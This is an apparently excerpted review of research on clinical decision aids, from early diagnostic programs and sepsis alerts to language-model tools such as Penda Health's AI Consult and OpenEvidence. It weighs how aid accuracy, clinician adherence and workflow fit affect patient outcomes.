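Experiments with planted errors can overstate over-reliance because people sometimes make the same mistake without the aid. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, could check this using errors the system made itself, because it produced suggestions even when doctors could not see them. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the system was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 56% of the time if they saw it and 39% if they did not. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 70% of the apparent over-reliance would have happened anyway. The difference was not statistically significant, and one author works for the company that makes the system.

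Planted errors are also far more common than most real ones. The advice was wrong in half the cases for the Pakistani physicians who received errors, and in just over half for the nurses. These rates exaggerate the total harm, since an aid that is wrong 5% of the time has far fewer chances to mislead anyone. But they may understate how often people follow each error, because users who keep seeing mistakes have reason to become more careful.

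The kind of error also matters. A blatant planted error is easier to catch than a subtle real one. But researchers can plant errors in easy cases, which people would have got right alone, while a real aid may fail mostly on hard cases that people would have got wrong anyway. Clinicians in laboratory studies also can't order another test or watch how the patient responds, either of which might reveal a mistake. Most of these experiments vary whether the advice is right without varying how much people trust the aid, so they can measure the harm from accepting wrong advice but not how much trust contributed to people accepting it.

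### How much extra adherence a weaker aid needs

Even with these limitations, the acceptance rates help show how much more readily people must follow a weaker aid for it to produce better outcomes. In the earlier example, a user is right 70% of the time and can have an aid that is 90% or 80% accurate. In 1,000 cases, the 90% aid has 270 chances to correct the user and 70 to mislead them, while the 80% aid has 240 and 140. The table assumes that users accept 83.5% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice from either aid, as in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot. Its last column counts losing a right answer as five times as bad as missing a correction. This might be realistic if following wrong advice leads to an unnecessary operation, while missing good advice only delays treatment.

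| Aid | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain, equal costs | Net gain, losses count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 225 | 35 | 190 | 50 |
| 80% accurate | 200 | 70 | 130 | −150 |

If all errors are equally harmful, users must follow the 80% aid about 46% more often than the 90% aid for the two to tie. This would happen, for example, if they accepted 83.5% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice from the 80% aid, but only 57% and 34% from the 90% aid. If they followed right and wrong advice equally often, they would have to follow the 80% aid twice as often as the 90% aid.

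The 80% aid does more harm than good once losing a right answer is more than about 2.9 times as bad as missing a correction. Beyond that point, the more often people follow the aid, the more harm it does. For the 90% aid, the threshold is about 6.4 times.

The pilot's rates are approximate because they include cases where the user would have agreed with the advice anyway. The dermatology physicians accepted 64% of right advice and 35% of wrong advice, counting only cases where the advice could change whether the answer was right. With these rates, the weaker aid needs 42% more adherence when losses and gains count equally, and it still does net harm when losses count five times as much as gains.

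If each right answer lost to bad advice counts five times as much as each wrong answer corrected, the weaker aid could still match the stronger one, provided its users accepted 83.5% of its right advice but only about 21% of its wrong advice. Greater caution would also help, even if users rejected much good advice as a result. If they were as cautious as the dermatology physicians were when they saw no supporting citation, they would accept 34% of right advice and 8% of wrong advice. With the 80% aid, they would correct about 82 wrong answers and lose 11 right ones, a net gain of about 26 under the same fivefold weighting.

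## Randomised trials of clinical decision aids

In most experiments on wrong advice, clinicians saw the aid's answer in every case. In a real clinic, they may never open the aid, so a trial there also measures the effect of adoption. Two trials of nearly the same aid, which was widely used in one and mostly ignored in the other, come closest to showing the effect of adoption when accuracy stays the same.

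### One aid, two levels of use

The aid helps clinicians decide whether a patient with a sore throat or a cough needs antibiotics. It uses clinical prediction rules, short checklists that produce a risk score. The pneumonia rule, for example, gives one point each for a temperature above 100°F, a pulse above 100, crackling sounds in the lungs, reduced breath sounds and the absence of asthma. The aid recommends only treating the symptoms if the score is low, and a chest X-ray and sometimes antibiotics if it is higher. It is built into the electronic patient record and appears when someone enters a relevant complaint or diagnosis.

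Thomas McGinn and colleagues ran the first trial, which Sederstrom (2014) describes in *Study Finds Use of CPR Tool Reduces Use of Antibiotics*. Several of the same researchers then tried the aid at many more sites, and Mann, Hess and colleagues report the results in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Infections*.

| | First trial, 2010–11 | Follow-up, 2015–18 |
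|---|---|---|
| Practices | 2, in one city | 33, in Wisconsin and Utah |
| Clinicians | 168 | 541 |
| Use of the aid when it appeared | 57.5% | 6.9% |
| Antibiotic prescribing relative to the control group (95% interval) | 0.74 (0.60–0.92) | 0.99 (0.87–1.11) |

In the first trial, clinicians with the aid were about a quarter less likely to prescribe antibiotics. In the follow-up, clinicians with the aid prescribed antibiotics in 35% of visits, compared with 36% in the control group, which was not a significant difference.

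The first rate of use counts clinicians who accepted the aid when it appeared, whereas the second counts those who completed the risk score. But Mann, Hess and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool*, put the first trial's rate at 68%, so the drop was very large by either measure.

Low use alone could explain why the follow-up found no effect. If the aid's effect is proportional to how often clinicians use it, and 57.5% use cut prescribing by 26%, then 6.9% use should cut it by about 3%, or roughly one percentage point. The follow-up could not have distinguished an effect that small from zero. The aid may therefore have worked as well as before whenever clinicians used it, or it may have stopped working altogether.

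An aid's effect may not be proportional to how often it is used, because clinicians choose when to use it. Mann and colleagues cite another study in which prescribing fell by 19% in the few visits where clinicians used the aid, but rose by 10% overall.

The two trials used the same pneumonia rule but possibly different rules for sore throats. According to Mann and colleagues, the first trial used the Centor rule, which the follow-up used for adults, but the first trial's abstract names the Walsh rule. In the follow-up, the control group also attended a session on the rules and on when to prescribe, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

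The aid was also triggered more readily in the follow-up trial. In the first trial, McGinn's team deliberately limited what triggered it, so it appeared in only about 3% of visits. In the follow-up, any cough, sore throat or upper respiratory infection was enough. Clinicians had seen only a handful of alerts of any kind around the time of the first trial, but a typical record system had hundreds by the time of the second. The designers tried to avoid adding to this burden by making the aid's first alert easy to ignore, but later suspected that clinicians had not noticed it.

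The researchers had consulted users at every stage. They watched clinicians work through simulated cases, adapted the aid to each health system's routine, and interviewed more than 75 staff when use was low. After six months, clinicians completed the score in 17% of cases in one system and 5% in the other. After another six months of adjustments and extra training, the rates were 14% and 4%.

Some clinicians told the interviewers that they had stopped opening the aid because they already knew the criteria. If so, low adoption doesn't always mean that good advice went unused, because a clinician who has memorised a five-item checklist can apply it without a computer. This would be an extreme case of overlap, in which the aid adds nothing to what the user already knows.

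These trials show that a large difference in use can matter more than a moderate difference in accuracy. Clinicians used the aid about eight times as often in the first trial as in the follow-up. If benefit were proportional to use, a rule a quarter as beneficial per use would have done more good at the first trial's rate than the original did at the follow-up's. But neither trial suggests that making an aid less accurate would increase its use that much. The rules were already short and simple, and in one of the two health systems, clinicians needed only five clicks to find and complete the score for an adult with a sore throat.

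Clinicians' willingness to use the aid also depended on the task. In the first trial, they accepted the throat tool 74.3% of the time and the pneumonia tool 42.5% of the time. They ordered fewer rapid throat tests than the control group, but about as many chest X-rays. A third trial gave the rules to nurses, who could see patients with mild symptoms themselves. Tiase, Tovar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 nurses and nursing managers from that trial for *Barriers and Enablers for Sustaining Nurse-Led Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The interviewees liked the throat tool, which let nurses assess a patient in as little as 15 minutes. Many nurses disliked the cough tool because they had to listen to the patient's lungs and feared missing something. Obstacles unrelated to the aid included staff turnover and a lack of free examination rooms. The trial's results on prescribing do not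 seem to have been published.

Other trials of similar aids broadly fit the same pattern. *Clinical decision support and appropriateness of antimicrobial prescribing*, by Samore, Bateman and colleagues, reports a trial in 12 rural communities in Utah and Idaho. In it, 71% of clinicians took part where the aid was available, and antibiotic prescribing fell. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* pooled studies of throat infections and found that the rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 14% (confidence interval 1% to 25%).

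### The record before language models

Most older aids had modest effects. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients. The aids ranged from pop-up reminders about vaccinations to tools built on prediction rules. On average, they raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, which would take a typical control group from 39% to about 45%.

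The improvement varied widely between trials, and in the most successful quarter it ranged from 10 to 62 points. It was about 14 points larger in children's medicine and about 3 points larger where few patients had been getting the recommended care. But these two factors explained almost none of the variation, and Kwan and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knows when an aid will produce a large improvement.

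Some features that affect use looked helpful when Kwan and colleagues examined them one at a time. Aids that required clinicians to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation did 4.8 points better than those that did not. Aids that let clinicians carry out the recommendation on the same screen, such as by ordering a test, did 4.4 points better. Neither advantage remained in the final combined analysis. Aids that combined several facts about a patient did no better than those that used one fact or none, but this is weak evidence about the effect of accuracy, since a simple reminder can be right every time.

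Improvements in recorded care rarely led to measurably better health. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results such as controlled blood pressure, hospital readmission or death, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Language models are much better at diagnosis than earlier decision aids, but doctors did not automatically benefit from using them. In Goh and colleagues' *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), 50 US physicians worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

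Part of this gap may be due to differences in prompting. The researchers wrote the prompts for the test of GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had no training in how to use it. Here, as in Bean and colleagues' study of members of the public, a model's score under expert prompting was a poor guide to how well people did when using it.

A second trial by the same group had a better result with the same family of models. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and about as high as GPT-4 alone, but spent roughly two minutes longer on each case. Because the tasks differed, comparing the two trials can't show why physicians made better use of the model in the second.

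Training physicians to use AI is an obvious remedy, but the trial in Pakistan trained all of its physicians, so it can't show how much the training helped. Like both GPT-4 trials, it also used written cases. To find out what happens with real patients, researchers have to test a model in a working clinic.

### Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. In 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a language model that reviewed a patient's notes when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 of its responses, rating 85 as good or outstanding and none as harmful. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

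*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda redesigned the aid around the way clinicians work. The second version runs in the background and automatically checks each stage of a visit. A green tick means no concerns were found, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red pop-up shows a warning that the clinician must read before continuing but can still reject.

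Penda gave up some potential accuracy to make its decision aid more practical. It chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because advice was of little use once the clinician had made a decision. It also relaxed the criteria for red warnings about gaps in a patient's history. The stricter warnings had been reasonable, but following them all would have required clinicians to change how they took notes too much. Elmalech and colleagues similarly gave up some quality by making their advice milder so that people would be more likely to accept it.

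Penda then randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have the new version. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda was introducing the aid as part of its own quality-improvement work and did not randomise patients, who saw whichever clinician was available. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the aid, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

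In the main period of the study, clinicians with the aid made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history and 10% fewer errors in ordering tests. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

These results need some caution because the reviewers saw only the notes, and an aid that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. Pairs of reviewers also agreed on whether a visit contained an error only moderately more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

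The results from the first month are the most useful for separating adherence from accuracy. Clinicians with the aid left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the control group, where the aid ran without showing anyone its warnings. Penda reviewed the warnings, found them generally good, and set out to persuade clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the aid's strengths and limits. Managers coached individual clinicians and showed them how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'.

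| | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an unresolved red warning, with the aid | 35–40% | down to 20% |
| Visits with an unresolved red warning, control group | 35–40% | about 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% | 13% |
| Reduction in errors in ordering tests | 14% | 10% |

In the first month, neither the reduction in diagnostic errors nor the reduction in treatment errors was statistically significant. Both reductions later more than doubled, although the underlying model did not change. This is some of the best evidence from real clinics that an organisation can get more benefit from an aid by working on how people use it.

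This is still only a before-and-after comparison, because Penda did not randomise the coaching. Engineers had also made the aid faster during the first month, because heavy traffic was delaying its responses, and they adjusted some of its warnings. Clinicians would probably have improved with practice anyway. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, and the effect on errors in ordering tests did not grow.

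Coaching people to clear warnings can also be dangerous, because it rewards them for following the aid whether or not it is right. Here it probably did more good than harm, because the warnings were related to diagnostic errors. Reviewers found such errors in 46% of the visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. Clinicians could therefore use the colours to decide which diagnoses to reconsider, much as they could use an informative confidence score. For the ordering of tests, where the aid reduced errors least, the colours had no clear relation to error rates.

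Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the aid's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the aid, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the control group.

### Did patients do better?

Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the aid said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and only about 39% of patients answered, so it is unclear from patients' own reports whether fewer errors led to better health.

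A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,347 of their patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis.

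Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the aid and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the aid. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the aid but only 9% of those in the control group. The adjusted result was not statistically significant either, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

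The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a smaller benefit. About 98% of patients did well in both groups, so even much better decisions by clinicians could have changed the outcome for only a few people.

The aid did improve the decisions that clinicians recorded. In a sample of 2,000 visits, an expert panel gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had it. NIHR Birmingham BRC reported this result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or in how they managed high blood pressure and malnutrition.

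The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the aid's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of their responses unjustified, which must include many cases of partial adherence. At least for the problems the aid noticed, there was much more to gain from higher adherence than from better advice.

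Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use. The evidence does not show that this difference caused the lack of a clear benefit, because the two studies measured adherence in different ways and the earlier one did not find a significant benefit to patients' health either. Some clinicians in the control group may also have had the aid in the earlier study and kept the habits they learned from it, which would make the groups more alike.

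### Accurate aids built into the work

An organisation can sometimes get clinicians to use an aid, without giving up accuracy, by building it into their workflow. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, did this with an AI system that reads mammograms. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial, the system first gave each scan a risk score, then one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the image. The score determined how many radiologists read each scan, so they did not have to decide whether to open the aid. They still made the final decision on whether to call a woman back.

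The trial randomised about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. In the final results (Gommers et al., *Lancet*, 2026), screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

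MASAI suggests that hospitals should consider changing the workflow before settling for a less accurate aid. The lesson may not carry over to every kind of decision. AI Consult also ran automatically, yet clinicians fully followed only a fifth of its red warnings. Reading a scan is a single, well-defined task, whereas a clinical officer has to weigh a warning against a waiting patient, a limited range of tests and a plan they may already have explained.

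None of these trials directly tests the strong claim, because each compared an aid with usual care. Kwan and colleagues excluded trials that compared one aid with another. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to either a more accurate aid or a less accurate one that they trusted more. Penda came close to the conditions for such a trial when it chose, for sensible reasons, a fast model over slower reasoning models. But every clinician who had the aid got the fast model, so nobody knows whether a slower one would have prevented more errors.

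## Clinical decision aids in routine use

Trials usually push clinicians to use an aid, and that pressure ends when the researchers leave. Records of routine practice show what happens afterwards, but they seldom include a fair comparison group. How well an aid does in these records may depend on its accuracy, on users' trust, or on how well it fits the order and pace of their work. People often blame distrust for failures that a poor fit with the work explains better.

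### Early aids that doctors did not adopt

In the early 1970s the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds wrote a program that estimated the most likely cause of sudden abdominal pain, such as appendicitis or a perforated ulcer. Their *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1972) reports that the program was right for 91.8% of 304 patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor on each case. The program never became standard equipment in British hospitals.

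Doctors do not seem to have distrusted the program. Adams, Chan and colleagues reported in 1986 that the eight centres that tried it used it in 75% of possible cases. Initial diagnoses were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.6%, and the share of appendicitis patients with a perforated appendix fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. But someone had to complete a structured form for every patient and enter it into a computer. The form may have produced much of the improvement by prompting junior doctors to ask the right questions, and a hospital could keep using the form without the program.

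MYCIN was a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. In *Antimicrobial selection by a computer* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues had eight specialists judge treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty. But no hospital used MYCIN in routine care. It had no link to patients' records, and doctors had to answer a long series of questions at a terminal, so few got as far as deciding whether to trust its advice.

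Emergency room doctors used the heart disease predictive instrument to estimate the probability that a patient had acute ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart. The calculation took about 20 seconds on a programmable calculator. Pozen, D'Agostino and colleagues (1984) tested the instrument on 2,320 patients in six New England hospitals. When doctors saw the probability, they sent 30% fewer patients without ischaemia to the coronary care unit and missed no more cases than before. Corey and Merenstein (1987) later found that doctors almost stopped using the instrument once a study no longer required it.

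The calculator took only twenty seconds, but a doctor also had to remember it, find it and enter the findings while a patient waited. Selker, Beshansky and colleagues (1998) removed these steps in a later version, in which the machine that recorded the heart trace calculated the probability and printed it at the top of the page. In a trial with 10,689 patients, the new version modestly reduced unnecessary admissions without turning away more patients who needed care. Doctors did not have to decide to open the aid, so the trial is better evidence about workflow than about trust.

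### Was the simple decision tree less accurate?

Doctors at a hospital in Michigan were sending about 90% of patients with severe chest pain to coronary care, whether or not they needed it. Lee Green and David Mehr gave the doctors the predictive instrument as a chart of probabilities. In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997), they report that decisions improved and stayed better after the chart was gone. The doctors had apparently learned which signs mattered and no longer needed the calculation.

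Green and Mehr therefore reduced the decision to three questions. If the heart trace shows an ST-segment change, the patient goes to coronary care. If it does not, and chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. If chest pain is the main complaint, the patient goes to coronary care only if at least one other warning sign from a short list is present.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who made the tree famous, reports that in the published comparison it caught more of the heart attacks than the instrument did and raised fewer false alarms. People sometimes describe the case as giving up accuracy to get an aid that doctors will use, but if his report is right, the tree was the more accurate aid, and the case is not an example of a less accurate aid producing better outcomes.

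The comparison also doesn't prove that the tree was better. It used only 89 patients, few of whom had heart attacks, so two or three different results could have changed the ranking. The tree was devised for the Michigan hospital where it was tested, which may have given it an advantage over a rule developed in New England. Green and Mehr did not run a trial of the tree's effect on patients' health. Their experience does suggest that an aid can sometimes be made much simpler with little or no loss of accuracy, so developers should check whether this is possible before assuming a trade-off between the two.

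### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software that scores patients continuously and alerts staff when the score is high. Researchers usually measure the software's accuracy by AUC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not.

Epic, an electronic patient records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that they found an AUC of 0.63, with 33% of sepsis cases detected and 12% of alerts correct. The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Patients whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated promptly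 made up only 7% of those with sepsis, so the alerts added little to what staff already knew.

Other hospitals had similar trouble. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives the model a pooled AUC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs at individual sites from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

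Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

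These four health systems came close to running the comparison needed to test the strong claim when they replaced a less accurate aid with a more accurate one and changed nothing else about how staff received alerts. But Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, so it shows only that the new alerts were correct more often.

Even the old model could help when a hospital organised the response well. MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four systems, randomised emergency department patients so that doctors and pharmacists saw the old model's warnings for only some of them. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) report that those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacists may have mattered as much as the model, since they could get the drugs to patients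 sooner.

Two other systems have more encouraging records than Epic's. TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, ran in five hospitals. COMPOSER, which can withhold a prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, ran in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego.

| System | Accuracy | Staff response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | AUC 0.65 (pooled) | Not measured in the validation studies | Not measured in the validation studies |
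| Epic, second version | AUC 0.82–0.92 | Not measured | Not measured |
| TREWS | Flagged 82% of sepsis cases | Evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those | 3.3 points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours |
| COMPOSER | AUC above 0.9 in development | Nurses dismissed about 6% of alerts as showing no infection | 1.9 points lower after its introduction |

The response figures for TREWS come from *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022), and the mortality figure comes from a companion study led by Adams. Wong and colleagues note that reported accuracy is higher for both TREWS and COMPOSER than for Epic's second version. The more accurate systems also had engaged staff and apparently fewer deaths. Nothing in the table suggests that a less accurate aid produced better outcomes, but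 the table cannot rule this out because the hospitals, staff and patients all differed.

### Why prompt responses can look better than they are

The TREWS mortality figure compares 6,877 patients with sepsis by how quickly a clinician confirmed the alert, not hospitals with and without the system. This matters because clinicians don't respond at random. They may confirm an alert quickly when the sepsis is obvious and dismiss it when the patient has confusing symptoms or several other illnesses.

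An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that an alert has no effect on 1,000 patients with sepsis. Half have obvious symptoms, and 10% of them die. The other half have confusing symptoms, and 22% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for obvious cases and 40% of those for confusing ones. Then 84 of the 600 patients with prompt responses die (14%), compared with 76 of the other 400 (19%), so the alert appears to lower mortality by five percentage points.

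Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which should remove some of this bias. But they could adjust only for differences captured in the record, which may not include a doctor's impression at the bedside. A clinician who had already decided to treat might also have confirmed the alert while ordering the drugs, so the confirmation would have resulted from good care rather than caused it. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

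Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem for COMPOSER by including all 6,217 patients with sepsis in a before-and-after comparison, regardless of who answered the alerts. Deaths were 17% lower than expected from the earlier trend. However, other aspects of care may have changed between 2021 and 2023, when the study took place. An alert can also lead staff to test and treat more mildly ill patients, who then count as sepsis cases and lower the death rate even if nobody's chances have improved. COMPOSER's workflow may also explain part of the difference, since each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month on average.

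Some of the best evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a simple alert based on three signs, which are fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Arabi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in Saudi hospital wards in random order, in a trial with 60,055 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. Wong and colleagues report that the second version of Epic's sepsis model is more accurate than this three-sign score. But the trial compared the alert with no alert, so a more accurate model might have saved more people in the same wards.

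### Alerts that clinicians override

Clinicians override most kinds of routine alert very often. In a review, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. A high override rate may reflect distrust or bad alerts.

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Prescribers overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy warnings and recommendations to adjust a drug for poor kidney function at similar rates, 77% and 78%, but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones.

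The hospitals therefore needed to make the allergy warnings more accurate and improve how prescribers responded to the kidney warnings. The override rate alone would not show this difference, because by that measure the two kinds of alert looked equally useless. Making the kidney alerts less accurate would not have helped, but removing the bad allergy warnings might have, if prescribers had stopped reading alerts carefully because so many were wrong.

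### A widely used aid that did not help

Computer-aided detection for mammography had the opposite problem to de Dombal's program. The software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to check. US regulators approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, soon began paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

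Two large studies found little benefit from computer-aided detection in mammography. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which adopted the software. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms read with and without it, 625,625 in total.

| | Fenton: before adoption | Fenton: after adoption | Lehman: without software | Lehman: with software |
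|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected among women who had cancer | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the increase in detected cancers could have been due to chance. In Lehman's study, the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software missed more cancers with it. They may have looked less carefully at areas it had not marked, though they may also have used it on different kinds of patients.

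The software's low accuracy explains its poor results better than workflow does. It fitted easily into the reading of a scan, but almost all of its marks were false alarms, which radiologists had to dismiss repeatedly. The Swedish screening trial had better results with a far more accurate system, so computer advice to radiologists does not inherently fail. Payment explains the software's adoption at least as well as trust does. Radiologists used it for three-quarters of one insurer's patients, but that very high rate of use was not evidence that it helped patients.

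### OpenEvidence and its rivals

High use is also central to the dispute over OpenEvidence. The NYU Langone study that ranked it below general-purpose models appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) reports that the study used 500 exam questions, 500 HealthBench conversations and 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked their hospital's own chatbot. The researchers added the doctors' questions after peer reviewers objected that general-purpose models had probably seen the public test questions, with answers, during training. On the doctors' questions, OpenEvidence only tied with the AI summaries in Google's search results.

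OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, repeated the objection about training data. Spichak reports that the company also alleged a conflict of interest, because it had refused the NYU team's request for access to its software to power the team's own medical chatbot. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce it. Its chief medical officer added that HealthBench uses language models as graders, which tend to give higher scores to answers like their own.

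Feng and colleagues found some support for this last point. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when it graded those in their study. But the AI graders generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so biased grading does not easily explain why OpenEvidence lost at NYU.

Feng's study has its own weaknesses. OpenEvidence approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper came out, and they published less than two weeks later. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149, or 1.2%, completed the evaluation. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who did not. The NYU study also used short questions typed by NYU's doctors, while Feng's used much longer ones written by OpenEvidence's users. Both rankings could be right for the questions each product's users ask.

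A third comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), tested for dangerous advice. It used 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. In the July 2026 version, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. UpToDate's tool was not among the four. If this ranking is right, many doctors already use one of the safer aids, so their use of it is not an example of relying on a trusted but less accurate aid.

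Wu and colleagues also randomised the cases of 101 physicians among three conditions: conventional resources, a chat window with GPT-5.4, or any tool the physicians liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' written plans, but the plans still scored below those of many models working alone. When physicians used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and left out much of its good advice. Had they added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's responses in those conversations.

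The scoring probably exaggerates how much good advice the doctors rejected. An automatic grader often marked something as omitted when a plan implied it but did not state it. A doctor might leave out routine counselling because it seemed obvious. The study also scored plans rather than patient outcomes.

In a press release, *Physicians Choose OpenEvidence Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined*, OpenEvidence (2026) drew a different lesson from the free-choice condition. Physicians used its product in 45 of their 202 responses (22.3%) and all other external chatbots in 40 (19.8%). The figure for other chatbots may leave out the GPT-5.4 window that the researchers supplied. The company calls such choices "the most demanding metric of a clinical tool", but the history of mammography software suggests that use is not a demanding test.

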